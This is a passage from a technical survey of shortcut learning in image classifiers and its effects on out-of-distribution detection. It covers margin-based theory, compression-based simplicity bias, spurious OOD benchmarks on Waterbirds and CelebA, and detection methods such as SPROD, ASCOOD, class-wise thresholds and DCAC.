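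Suppose there is only one minority example. The squares of its 298 noise values sum to about 298. If the classifier sets its noise weights to 2/298 times these values (with the sign of the label), it adds 2 to the example's margin and brings it to +1. The squares of these noise weights sum to 4/298, or about 0.013. The noise weights also slightly shift the margins of the other examples, and correcting for this raises the total from about 0.02 to about 0.04. Using the shortcut and memorising the minority example still requires a far smaller sum of squared weights than using the core feature.

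Each additional minority example needs its own correction, so the advantage shrinks as their number, k, grows. The theorem proved by Puli and colleagues covers n training examples with d numbers each and a shortcut of scale B. For large enough n, the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), if three conditions hold:

- Fewer than a tenth of the training examples are minority examples.
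- d is at least a constant times k·log(3n).
- B is larger than a constant times √(d/k).

The classifier's accuracy on new minority examples is then at most 50%. The experiment had about 100 minority examples out of 1,000, which puts it at the edge of the first condition.

Memorisation makes the problem harder to detect from the training data. In the XOR network, p_y stayed low on minority examples. Here p_y is close to 1 on every training example, even though the classifier misclassifies most new minority examples. These errors should also become very confident as training continues, because scaling all the weights scales every output by the same factor. This is an inference from the linear model, as the experiments measured accuracy and loss but not confidence.

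The proposed remedy is to stop rewarding ever larger margins. A linear classifier with fewer inputs than training examples must use only the core feature if it gives every training example the same margin, because a shortcut would raise the margins of majority examples and lower those of minority examples. Puli and colleagues therefore tested four losses that penalise margins above a certain size. For each dataset, they reported accuracy on the worst group, meaning the combination of class and shortcut on which the classifier did worst.

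On Waterbirds, which shows birds against land or water, worst-group accuracy rose from 71% with cross-entropy to between 76% and 80%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender, it rose from 73% to between 79% and 83%. These are averages of only two runs. With ordinary cross-entropy, changing the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) altered the CelebA result by more than 20 percentage points. How long a shortcut lasts can therefore depend on training settings as well as on the data.

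Lim and colleagues argue that maximising margins cannot be the only cause. They show that a very strong penalty on the size of the output gives a linear network the same decision boundary as training with squared error, and that this boundary can still favour the shortcut. For clusters at right angles to each other, with centres at distance 1 from the origin, the weight on a cluster's direction has size

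w = π / (v + π)

where π is the cluster's share of the data and v is the variance within clusters. Suppose each majority cluster holds 45% of the data and each minority cluster holds 5%. With v = 0.1, the weights are 0.82 and 0.33. With v = 0.001, they are almost equal, at 0.998 and 0.98. Common features keep their advantage only if the examples within a cluster vary enough.

The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the core feature. Puli and colleagues use a task in which the core feature is exact, so a classifier can give every example the same margin. In the clustered data, every feature varies from one example to the next, so equal margins are impossible and the best compromise favours the larger clusters. Photographs probably resemble the clustered data more, which may be why limiting the margins improved worst-group accuracy without closing the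 gap.

### When more data changes the feature

So far, "how long" has meant the number of training steps. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, ask instead how many different examples a network needs before it prefers the core feature. Their theory treats learning as compression. It predicts that a network will choose the rule that gives the shortest total description of the training labels:

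total length = length of the rule + N × average bits per label

N is the number of training examples. The average number of bits per label measures how poorly the rule predicts the labels. It is zero when the rule is always right and certain. A shortcut is a short rule that leaves some uncertainty about each label. The core feature takes longer to describe but predicts better, so it becomes the better choice once N is large enough.

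For example, a shortcut with λ = 0.1 leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty per label. If the core rule is always right but takes 5,000 more bits to describe, the two descriptions are equally long at 5,000/0.47, or about 10,700 examples. The theory predicts that a classifier trained on fewer examples than this will learn the shortcut, and that one trained on more will learn the core feature.

Marty and colleagues estimate the length of a rule from how quickly a network learns it. They train the network on larger and larger samples in which only one feature predicts the label. After each round, they measure how much worse it predicts new examples than the fully trained network does. The sum of these differences is the estimated length, so a rule counts as "simple" if a network can learn it from few examples.

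In a test on a version of Colored-MNIST, networks trained on small samples relied on colour and those trained on larger samples relied on the digit's shape, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts a sudden switch, but the change was gradual, probably because a real network can use both features at once.

More data can also make a network less reliable. In a second experiment, the images had watermarks that predicted the label better than the digit did, but the network had to memorise many different patterns to use them. Networks relied on the digit at intermediate sample sizes and switched to the watermarks when they had more data. A larger set of watermark patterns delayed the switch. Across all the experiments, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. Marty and colleagues could vary the features separately in these tests, and they note that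 real tasks usually involve several features that each predict the label only partly.

### Warning signs during training

A network can also learn a shortcut late. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, trained small convolutional networks to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9. A single coloured pixel in the corner of the training images always revealed the label. In many runs, the network was at first about equally accurate with and without the pixel, but its accuracy without the pixel then collapsed. This suggests that it had probably learned something about the digits before it came to depend on the pixel.

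Monin tested whether measurements from the training data could predict this failure. Failure meant that accuracy with and without the pixel differed by more than five percentage points, and that this gap lasted for most of the next 90 steps. A logistic regression used the previous 100 training steps to predict whether failure would begin within the next 200. Half of the test cases were positive, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

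| Measurements used | Accuracy on new convolutional networks | Accuracy on a different architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Training time only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Weights and gradients | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| All nine measurements | 0.74 | 0.58 |

Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the classes. Without retraining the predictor, only confidence and entropy predicted failure about as well on the second architecture, a fully connected network, as on the first. This is consistent with the finding that confidence can fail to separate right from wrong predictions, because Monin averaged confidence over whole batches and tracked it over time. The average could reveal a change in the network without identifying which inputs the network would get wrong.

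Among convolutional networks that never failed, a predictor using only the current values of all nine measurements gave false warnings 75% to 82% of the time. Adding the average, variation and slope over the previous 100 steps reduced this to about 3%. Every fully connected network in the test eventually failed, so their false-warning rate is unknown. Monin left out runs that failed too early to provide enough history. An accuracy of 0.65 is also too low for a dependable alarm.

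### When a shortcut fades

A shortcut fades with less training data when the minority share is larger. In the compression example, reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the number of examples needed for the core feature to become the better choice from about 10,700 to about 62,000. With λ = 0, the core feature never becomes the better choice, however much data there is. In experiments by Marty and colleagues, networks likewise stopped relying on colour at smaller sample sizes when it predicted the label less reliably.

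In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a network on chest X-rays selected so that every image of an enlarged heart came from one X-ray view and every normal image came from another. The network's accuracy was 98% on validation images with the same pattern but 40% on images that broke it.

How long a shortcut lasts also depends on how hard it is to learn relative to the core feature. In tests with corner patches from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels, Lim and colleagues found that networks learned larger patches more easily. When the core feature is harder to learn, the network needs more examples before that feature is worth using.

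More examples help in a way that more passes through the same ones may not. The linear classifier of Puli and colleagues kept its shortcut for 50,000 passes because it could memorise the exceptions. If the minority share and the number of input dimensions stay fixed, adding data increases the number of exceptions until their theorem no longer applies. Memorising the exceptions becomes steadily harder, though this does not prove that the shortcut disappears.

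Counterexamples chosen to contradict the shortcut can work with far fewer pictures. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures for 30 passes, then continued training with a small, slightly brighter patch in the corner of every car picture. The share of other test pictures whose predicted class changed when they added the patch, their measure of sensitivity to it, rose from 0.012 to 0.335, so learning the core feature first had not protected the network. Accuracy on cars without the patch was only 48%, which suggests that the network also treated a missing patch as evidence against a car.

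They then trained the network further on a few added pictures mixed with a much larger sample of other training pictures. About half of the added pictures were counterexamples that showed the patch on something other than a car, with the correct label. The rest were cars without the patch. One control used the same pictures without the patch, and another used random pictures. The table shows how far sensitivity fell from 0.335.

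| Number of pictures added | With patched counterexamples | Same pictures, no patch | Random pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.137 | 0.088 | 0.084 |
| 50 | 0.234 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| 200 | 0.277 | 0.078 | 0.081 |

With 50 added pictures, sensitivity fell to about 0.101 and accuracy on cars rose to 80%. The control without the patch reduced sensitivity by 0.087, so more than a third of the improvement would have happened without the counterexamples. The remaining 0.146 is the effect of the patch, and it had the same direction in all five independently trained networks. Zhang and colleagues could make these counterexamples only because they already knew the shortcut. Even with 200 added pictures, sensitivity was still about 0.06, roughly five times its level before the network saw the patch.

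## Waterbirds and CelebA: a shared background defeats the detector

The sheep in the meadow, which a classifier relying on grass would confidently call a cow, was a made-up example. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) were the first to systematically test such inputs. They varied how well a shortcut predicted the label in the training data and measured how many OOD images a detector accepted. Detection generally got worse as the shortcut got stronger, and it was worst for images that contained the shortcut.

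### Spurious and non-spurious OOD inputs

Ming and colleagues treat each image as a combination of a core feature and an environmental feature, such as the background. A spurious OOD input has an environmental feature from the training data but no core feature of any trained class. For a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds, a boat on water is a spurious OOD input. A non-spurious OOD input, such as a cat indoors, shares neither feature with the training data. Most standard benchmarks contain only non-spurious OOD inputs.

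A water background is equally misleading behind a landbird and behind a boat, but a detector should accept only the landbird. The landbird is a minority example, which is in-distribution and has a correct label, whereas the boat is a spurious OOD input and has no correct label.

### Varying the strength of the shortcut

The Waterbirds dataset consists of bird photographs pasted onto scenes of land or water. Its correlation, r, is the share of waterbirds that appear on water and of landbirds that appear on land, so the minority share λ is 1 − r. Ming and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, four times at each of three correlations. The spurious OOD images were scenes of land and water without birds. The non-spurious ones were house numbers (SVHN) and two collections of other scenes (LSUN and iSUN).

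The detector used the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. For cat, dog and horse logits of 4, 2 and 1, the sum is 64.7 and the energy score is 4.17. Raising every logit by the same amount raises the energy score but doesn't change the confidence.

| Correlation r | FPR95, spurious OOD (± standard deviation) | FPR95, non-spurious OOD (average of three sets) | Classification accuracy |
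|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.89 ± 12.40 | 19.20 | 96.93% |
| 0.7 | 74.22 ± 13.12 | 37.35 | 96.64% |
| 0.9 | 74.39 ± 12.50 | 51.32 | 94.67% |

The results for spurious OOD varied a lot between runs. With four runs per setting, the rise from 59.89 to 74.39 is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. There was almost no change between r = 0.7 and r = 0.9. The rise for non-spurious OOD is much clearer. On iSUN, for example, FPR95 rose from 19.69 to 57.40, an increase of about four times its standard error. A background shortcut can therefore weaken the detection of images that don't contain that background.

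At r = 0.5 the background carries no information about the label, but the detector still accepted about 60% of the empty scenes, so the correlation can't explain these errors. The scenes probably look too much like the training images, which also consist mostly of land or water.

A third dataset, ColorMNIST, gave a clearer result for spurious OOD. It contains the digits 0 and 1 on coloured backgrounds, and its spurious OOD images show other digits on the same colours. (It is not the Colored-MNIST of the previous section.) FPR95 rose from 5.40 to 13.5 to 30.45 as the share of digits on their usual colours rose from 50% to 70% to 90%. These increases are much larger than the variation between runs.

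In the CelebA experiment, the classifier labelled hair in photographs of celebrities as grey or not grey. In the training set, 82.9% of the people with grey hair were men and 82.9% of the others were women, so gender was the shortcut. The spurious OOD images showed bald men. FPR95 was 71.28 for these images and averaged 13.94 for non-spurious ones. Lowering the correlation to 0.7 reduced FPR95 for bald men only slightly, to 70.18, a difference within the noise.

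Ming and colleagues also checked the network's predicted classes for spurious OOD images. It labelled 93.9% of the water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the land scenes "landbird", which is strong evidence that it used the background. It also labelled 86.5% of the bald men "grey hair". Gender may explain this result, but bald men also tend to be older, so the network may have responded to other signs of age.

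### Five ways to score the same network

Ming and colleagues then compared five scores on networks trained with a strong shortcut. Three use the network's output: confidence, the energy score and ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the image before measuring confidence. The other two use its internal features. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for how widely the features vary. The Gram score checks whether features occur together in the same patterns as in the training data.

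The table shows FPR95 for spurious OOD, followed by the figure for non-spurious OOD.

| Score | ColorMNIST (90% on usual colours) | Waterbirds (r = 0.7) | CelebA (r ≈ 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 42.99 / 3.15 | 74.68 / 47.53 | 83.70 / 22.60 |
| ODIN | 38.06 / 1.88 | 77.25 / 34.06 | 81.07 / 11.49 |
| Energy | 30.45 / 7.65 | 74.22 / 37.35 | 71.28 / 13.94 |
| Mahalanobis | 14.97 / 0.04 | 69.35 / 0.80 | 78.75 / 2.33 |
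| Gram | 4.33 / 0.05 | 58.25 / 0.65 | 81.21 / 3.11 |

The feature-based scores almost solved the non-spurious task, but they still accepted most spurious OOD images on Waterbirds and CelebA. On CelebA the energy score had the lowest FPR95 for bald men, although the Mahalanobis score had a slightly higher AUROC (83.12% against 82.04%). Bald men may be hard to detect because, in a plot of the network's features, their features lie between the clusters for grey and other hair and partly overlap with them. The house numbers form a separate cluster.

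### Theorem 1: any confidence without a core feature

Ming and colleagues also proved that a classifier can be highly confident about an input with no core feature. In their model, the label y is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. The core feature z_inv follows a normal distribution with mean yμ_inv and variance σ_inv². The environmental features z_e are also normally distributed, with mean yμ_e and variance σ_e². The values of μ_e and σ_e differ between environments, such as the regions where photographers took the pictures, while μ_inv and σ_inv stay the same.

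Requiring the same classifier to be optimal in every environment does not always remove shortcuts. If there are no more environments than environmental features, and the means μ_e are linearly independent, some weighted combination of the environmental features is equally useful in every environment. That is, there is a unit vector p for which p·μ_e/σ_e² equals the same β > 0 in every environment.

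Suppose two environmental features each have variance 1, and let y = +1 mean "waterbird". For waterbirds, the features have means of 1 and 0.5 in coastal pictures, and −1 and 2 in inland pictures. The first feature is unreliable alone because it indicates opposite classes in the two regions. But the combination s = 0.6 × (first feature) + 0.8 × (second feature) has a mean of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 on the coast and −0.6 + 1.6 = 1 inland. For landbirds, the mean of s is −1 in both regions. A classifier can therefore use s as if it were a core feature, with β = 1.

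The theorem then takes four steps:

1. The classifier's log-odds for y = +1 are 2μ_inv·z_inv/σ_inv² + 2βs + log(η/(1 − η)).
2. An OOD input has no core feature, so its z_inv is at right angles to μ_inv and the first term is zero.
3. The probability of y = +1 is therefore ψ(2βs + log(η/(1 − η))), where ψ is the sigmoid function.
4. For any probability c between 0 and 1, the input reaches exactly c when s = (1/2β) · log(c(1 − η)/(η(1 − c))).

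In the example, let the classes be equally common, so η = 0.5 and the last term of the log-odds is zero. The classifier labels an empty scene with the typical value s = 1 as "waterbird" with confidence ψ(2) = 0.88. A confidence of 0.99 requires s = ½ · log 99, or about 2.30. Since s has a standard deviation of 1, about 10% of the scenes typical of waterbirds exceed this value.

The theorem proves only that such inputs exist. How common they are depends on the core feature. Suppose the core feature is a single number with mean +1 or −1 and variance 1, so that it is exactly as informative as s. The classifier is then right 92% of the time, but a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs also accepts about 88% of spurious OOD inputs. A classifier that ignored s would give every spurious OOD input a confidence of 0.5, so the detector could reject them all. But that classifier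 would be right only 84% of the time, so ordinary training favors keeping the shortcut.

Training methods designed to find features that work in every environment helped little. Of the five that Ming and colleagues tried, the best was group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss on the worst combination of class and environment. It lowered FPR95 for spurious OOD from 74.22 to 70.79 on Waterbirds and from 71.28 to 68.77 on CelebA. Both changes are smaller than one standard deviation between runs. The theorem predicts that such methods can fail, but these results don't show that the networks had found a combination like s.

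### High accuracy with poor detection

On ColorMNIST with the strongest shortcut, the classifier labelled 99.97% of in-distribution images correctly. If these images had the same mix of colours as the training set, one in ten had an unusual colour, and the classifier labelled nearly all of those correctly too. It had therefore learned the digits' shapes, but the detector still accepted 30% of the new digits.

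The margin model of Qiu and colleagues can explain this combination. In that model, minority examples have a margin of γ_c − γ_s. A spurious OOD input has no core feature, so its output has size γ_s. The table extends the earlier calculation for λ = 0.1 to such inputs.

| γ_c | γ_s | Majority examples | Minority examples | Spurious OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 0.90 (right) | 0.90 (wrong) | 0.90 |
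| 2.00 | 1.28 | 0.96 (right) | 0.67 (right) | 0.78 |
| 3.00 | 1.16 | 0.98 (right) | 0.86 (right) | 0.76 |

At γ_c = 2.00 the network classifies every example correctly, but it assigns higher confidence to spurious OOD inputs than to minority examples. Because minority examples make up 10% of the data, a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs can be no higher than 0.67. That threshold accepts every spurious OOD input, so FPR95 is 100% even though AUROC is 0.90. If minority examples made up less than 5% of the data, the threshold could be higher, but the detector would then reject all the minority examples as well.

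Accuracy can recover well before detection does. Classification is perfect once γ_c exceeds γ_s, but spurious OOD inputs receive lower confidence than every in-distribution input only when γ_c exceeds 2γ_s.

### SPROD: separate averages for minority examples

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose a detector called SPROD that needs no labels for the shortcut. It takes features from a pretrained network, scales each image's features to length 1 and works in three stages:

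1. It averages the features of each class to obtain a prototype.
2. It assigns every training image to the nearest prototype. Within each class, it then computes one average for the correctly classified images and another for each group mistaken for a particular other class.
3. It reassigns each image to the nearest of its own class's new averages and recomputes them.

A new image's OOD score is its distance to the nearest final prototype. The method assumes that misclassified training images share a shortcut with the class they are mistaken for. Waterbirds mistaken for landbirds, for example, should mostly be standing on land. Stage 2 cannot separate minority examples if the first prototypes classify them all correctly, and it can create a misleading group if the errors come from blur or wrong labels.

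The additional prototypes probably help because they bring minority examples closer to a prototype. A detector can then use a stricter distance threshold and still accept 95% of in-distribution images.

Zohrabi and colleagues compared SPROD with 11 other scores on five datasets, using a pretrained ResNet-50 without further training. The table shows FPR95 for spurious OOD. The nearest-neighbour score (KNN) uses the distance to the closest training images.

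| Training data | Confidence | KNN | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 87.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| CelebA | 98.7 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| UrbanCars | 97.3 | 42.5 | 19.0 |
| Animals MetaCoCo | 83.8 | 79.9 | 70.1 |
| Spurious ImageNet | 74.1 | 70.4 | 58.0 |
| Average | 88.4 | 58.4 | 49.1 |

On Waterbirds, KNN did as well as SPROD without treating shortcuts specially, so most of the improvement over confidence scores came from measuring distances between pretrained features. Training the network further on Waterbirds generally made detection worse. The refined prototypes helped most on UrbanCars, where both the background and an object beside the car act as shortcuts. Most shortcuts in Spurious ImageNet are tied to a single class, which does not fit SPROD's assumption well.

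SPROD barely helped on CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair. It accepted 93.7% of the bald men as in-distribution, and its AUROC was 61.6%. Its FPR95 for non-spurious OOD inputs was 0.0 on all five datasets, but it averaged 49 percentage points higher for spurious ones.

In another test, Zohrabi and colleagues kept SPROD's prototypes but converted the distances to probabilities with a softmax. Detection became much worse, especially with two classes. A softmax over two distances depends only on the difference between them, so an image far from both prototypes can still get a high probability if it is slightly closer to one.

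### Training on damaged images

*Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (Regmi, 2026) changes the training instead. Its method, ASCOOD, damages the core feature in training images and trains the network to give uncertain predictions on the damaged images. To damage an image, ASCOOD computes the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to each pixel and adds a multiple of these gradients to the image, in some versions only where they are largest. The training loss combines ordinary cross-entropy on the original images with a penalty for any departure from equal class probabilities on the damaged ones.

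ASCOOD assumes that the largest gradients lie on the core feature. This is somewhat circular, because a network that relies on water may have its largest gradients in the water. The method would then damage the shortcut, keep the bird and train the network to make low-confidence predictions on birds. Regmi acknowledges that the gradients are unreliable early in training, but expects them to improve as the network learns.

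*Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024), an earlier version of the work, compares several ways to make the damaged images. For Waterbirds with a correlation of about 0.9, confidence after ordinary training gave an FPR95 of 60.41 on spurious OOD.

| Images on which the network learned to be unsure | FPR95, spurious OOD |
|---|---|
| Unaltered training images | 71.16 |
| Images with random noise added | 40.44 |
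| Images with randomly chosen pixels shuffled | 19.48 |
| Images with the large-gradient pixels shuffled | 13.21 |
| Images with the large gradients subtracted | 14.14 |
| Images with the large gradients added | 11.37 |

Shuffling random pixels already gave most of the improvement, so ASCOOD does not depend entirely on finding the bird. Choosing pixels by their gradients reduced FPR95 by another six points, which suggests that the gradients helped locate the bird. The test may also favour the method, because the OOD images are empty scenes and a picture with a badly damaged bird looks much like one.

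With gradients added, detection on Waterbirds was only slightly worse for spurious OOD inputs (11.37) than for non-spurious ones (10.02). Classification accuracy was almost unchanged, at 93.59% compared with 93.72% after ordinary training.

The gap between spurious and non-spurious OOD inputs remained large on CelebA. FPR95 fell from 56.00 to 42.62 for bald men but was 0.02 for non-spurious inputs. According to Regmi, the CelebA result came from adding random noise rather than using gradients, so it is not evidence that gradients can locate hair. The method may have worked less well on CelebA because a face with noisy hair looks less like a bald man than a damaged bird picture looks like an empty scene.

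ASCOOD needs no outside images for training, but Regmi chose its settings separately for each dataset, using a validation set of OOD images. Someone who does not know what OOD inputs to expect may not be able to tune it as well.

### Different baselines in different papers

The results of these papers are hard to compare because even their baselines disagree. The table shows FPR95 for spurious OOD.

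| Dataset and score | Ming and colleagues | Zohrabi and colleagues | Regmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, confidence | 74.68 | 87.9 | 60.41 |
| Waterbirds, Mahalanobis | 69.35 | 49.2 | 93.60 |
| CelebA, confidence | 83.70 | 98.7 | 56.00 |
| CelebA, Mahalanobis | 78.75 | 96.0 | 90.91 |

Some of the differences have obvious causes. Ming and colleagues used a Waterbirds correlation of 0.7, while it was about 0.9 in the other two papers. Zohrabi and colleagues used a different network and hair colour.

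Ming et al. and Regmi both fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 for 30 epochs to recognise grey hair, with a correlation of about 0.8. But the Mahalanobis score did slightly better than confidence in Ming et al.'s experiment and much worse in Regmi's. The advantage of feature-based scores therefore seems to depend on details of the training.

Methods that match images with text descriptions of the classes are affected too. Zohrabi and colleagues collected published Waterbirds results for one such method, Maximum Concept Matching. Its FPR95 was 5.87 in one paper, 14.45 in another and 25.66 in a third.

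## Errors that collect in particular classes

On Waterbirds, each background supported one of the two classes, and the network labelled most empty water scenes "waterbird". Other shortcuts suggest a single class out of many. For example, a bird feeder suggests a hummingbird, but a picture without a feeder could belong to almost any class. With this kind of class-conditional bias, confident errors collect in the class that the cue suggests.

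### A cue attached to one class

Suppose a training set has 1,000 pictures, 100 from each of ten classes. A cue appears in 95% of the pictures of class A and in 1% of the pictures of every other class, which makes 95 pictures of A and 9 of other classes. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a picture with the cue belongs to A:

P(A | cue) = (0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.095 / 0.104 ≈ 0.91

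A calibrated model that uses only the cue will label all 104 of these pictures "A" with the same confidence, 0.91. Of these labels, 95 are right and nine are wrong. For a picture without the cue, the model gives A a probability of 0.006 and each other class 0.11, so all its confident predictions, right or wrong, are predictions of A.

The figure of 0.91 holds only while the cue stays rare in the other classes. If 20% of the pictures in those classes had the cue after deployment, "A" would be correct for only 35% of all pictures with the cue, but the model would still output 0.91.

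*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) searched nine million photographs for ones that contained a shortcut but not the object, and kept those that several ImageNet classifiers all assigned to the object's class. The classifiers labeled bird feeders without birds "hummingbird" and jets of water "fireboat". Because the search kept only misclassified pictures, it shows that such errors exist but doesn't measure how common they are.

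In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked models that answer questions about images whether an object was present in pictures that did not contain it. On a set of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini wrongly answered yes for 11.2% of pictures with a related cue and 1.4% of pictures without one. For Qwen3.5, the rates were 6.8% and 0.3%. These averages are for the worst cue found for each object, so a typical cue would have a smaller effect. The effect also varied greatly between classes.

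### Why one threshold is not enough

Most networks use the core feature as well as the cue. In the ten-class example, the cue multiplies the odds of A against any other class by 0.95/0.01 = 95. Suppose the shape in each picture is ten times as likely under the true class as under any other, and that shape and cue are independent within each class. Bayes' rule then gives these results, where B is one of the other nine classes:

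| Picture | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Class A with the cue | A (right) | 0.99 |
| Class B with the cue | A (wrong) | 0.84 |
| Class B without the cue | B (right) | 0.55 |

A single threshold high enough to reject the error also rejects the correct prediction of B. With separate thresholds of 0.9 for predictions of A and 0.5 for predictions of B, the detector accepts both correct predictions and rejects the error.

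Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) noticed that a threshold chosen to accept 95% of all in-distribution pictures accepts far more than 95% of some classes and far less of others. The overall number of false alarms therefore changes whenever the mix of classes changes. In *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, they proposed giving existing detectors a separate threshold for each predicted class, so that the detectors accept about 95% of the in-distribution pictures in each class.

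The same problem occurs in tissue images from drug-safety studies. According to *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), a threshold that accepted 99% of all scores rejected almost no healthy tissue but a significant fraction of the known abnormalities. The study also adopted a separate threshold for each class.

A separate threshold for each class helps only if errors score lower than correct predictions of the same class. In the model that uses only the cue, errors and correct predictions for class A both score 0.91, so no threshold can distinguish them.

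A classifier can even be more confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of medical benchmarks, includes a classifier that identifies instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery. When it predicted "Grasper", its mean confidence was 79% on familiar data and 94% on images of robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs. A stricter confidence threshold for "Grasper" would therefore tend to reject real graspers first. Detectors based on the classifier's output had an average AUROC of 0.34 on the pig surgery images, which is worse than guessing.

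Most of the robotic instruments lay near the graspers in the network's feature space. Gutbrod and colleagues suspect that the classifier uses "Grasper" for any instrument that doesn't clearly belong to another class. Scores that use internal features did better than confidence. ViM, which combines features with logits, had an AUROC of 0.81 across the benchmark's unfamiliar surgical images, compared with 0.50 for confidence.

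### Grape diseases on maize and cassava

Wang (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset*, studied a similar bias in an object detector, a network that draws boxes around the objects it finds and gives each box a class and a confidence. Unlike a classifier, a detector can leave a picture unlabeled.

The dataset has 3,288 pictures and 11,995 boxes for six grape diseases. For five diseases, the boxes mostly surround individual patches of damage, and the median box covers 0.6% to 8% of the picture, depending on the disease. For mosaic virus, most boxes surround a whole leaf, and the median is 43%. Mosaic virus is the rarest class, with 4.9% of the boxes, yet the detector scored highest on it.

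Wang then ran the detector on 5,156 pictures of cassava, maize and tomato plants, none of which can have a grape disease. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, it drew 12,221 boxes, all false. It labelled 65.7% of them mosaic virus and 31.3% botrytis, a grey mould whose boxes were the second largest in the training data. The training pictures include almost no healthy plants. This may explain the number of false boxes, but not why two thirds of them went to one class.

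At a confidence threshold of 0.7, the detector still wrongly found mosaic virus in 744 of the pictures, down from 1,408 at 0.5. Wang concludes that thresholds don't solve the problem, but does not report how many real cases the higher thresholds would miss.

To test whether the large boxes caused the bias, Wang changed the training labels in four ways and retrained the detector each time. The counts below come from lower-resolution versions of the test images, so the baseline is smaller than 12,221.

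| Change to the training labels | False mosaic boxes | Other false boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,379 | 3,797 | 9,176 |
| Mosaic boxes shrunk to a quarter of their area | 1,805 | 4,166 | 5,971 |
| Mosaic class removed | 0 | 7,056 | 7,056 |
| Botrytis boxes shrunk to a quarter of their area | about 2,990 | about 970 | 3,956 |
| Black rot boxes merged into one per picture | 3,718 | 3,714 | 7,432 |

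Shrinking the mosaic boxes reduced false mosaic boxes by 66%. The pictures, the number of boxes and their classes stayed the same, so box size had a large effect on the bias.

Removing the mosaic class was less effective because many of the errors moved to other classes. False boxes rose from 3,537 to 5,350 for botrytis and from 215 to 1,225 for downy mildew. The total number of false boxes fell by 23%, compared with 35% when Wang shrank the boxes. The detector without the mosaic class also had 10.5% fewer training pictures, which may have affected its result.

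Wang tested whether unfamiliar plants go to whichever class has the largest boxes, as these results might suggest. Black rot had the smallest boxes, so Wang replaced all its boxes in each picture with one box that enclosed them. The median black rot box then covered 40% of the picture, and the class had about as many boxes as mosaic virus. If box size decided where the errors went, black rot should have attracted many of them, but its false boxes fell from 38 to zero, while mosaic virus still received half of the total.

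Wang therefore concludes that box size determines how strong the bias is, but not which classes it favors. Large boxes can strengthen a model's existing tendency to assign unfamiliar inputs to a particular class, but they are not enough to create that tendency.

The experiments measure a class-conditional bias toward mosaic virus on these inputs, but they do not identify the visual cue behind it. Wang first suspected large green areas, but their size had almost no correlation with mosaic predictions (−0.09). The mosaic pictures may instead look most like the other crops overall, but Wang did not test this.

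Each retraining was also run only once. Wang used five random seeds to estimate how much accuracy on grape pictures normally varies, but did not do the same for the number of false boxes. Shrinking the botrytis boxes reduced false mosaic boxes by 44%, although the mosaic labels had not changed, and Wang has no explanation for this.

### Using the errors' resemblance to one another

If a shared cue sends unfamiliar inputs to the same class, those inputs should have similar features. *DCAC* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a ResNet-50 and in the image-and-text model CLIP. In both, OOD images assigned to a class with low confidence had features that were, on average, more similar to those of OOD images confidently assigned to that class than to those of in-distribution images assigned to it.

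DCAC (Dynamic Class-Aware Cache) uses the uncertain images to lower the network's confidence in similar ones. It works on a stream of test images and needs no further training:

1. The network computes the image's features f, logits z and class probabilities p. DCAC calculates the entropy of p, which is high when the network is unsure.
2. If the entropy is above the 95th percentile for the training images, DCAC stores f and p in a cache for the predicted class. Each cache holds 20 images in the ImageNet experiments, and a new image replaces the oldest one when the cache is full.
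3. DCAC measures the similarity s_i between the current image and every cached image i, in all the classes' caches.
4. It multiplies each cached image's probabilities by s_i, adds up the results and subtracts a multiple of the sum from the logits.

The corrected logits are

ẑ = z − α × (s_1p_1 + s_2p_2 + … + s_Np_N)

where N is the number of cached images and α, usually 0.9, sets the strength of the correction. For each cached image, DCAC uses only the largest probabilities (the top 20 on ImageNet) and sets the rest to zero. Any logit-based OOD score can then use ẑ in place of z.

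For example, suppose an image of an aeroplane gets logits of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and horse, which gives "cat" a confidence of 0.84. The caches hold three uncertain images, each with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a similarity of 0.8 to the aeroplane. The correction lowers the logits to 2.92, 1.35 and 0.57, and the confidence to 0.77. A real cat with the same original logits but a similarity of only 0.3 to the cached images would have a confidence of 0.82 after the correction, so it would now score higher than the aeroplane.

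The table shows FPR95 with and without DCAC. The first two rows are averages over four OOD datasets that differ clearly from ImageNet, and the last two use datasets closer to it. ASH-S removes most of a network's internal activations before scoring, and CSP compares images with additional text labels.

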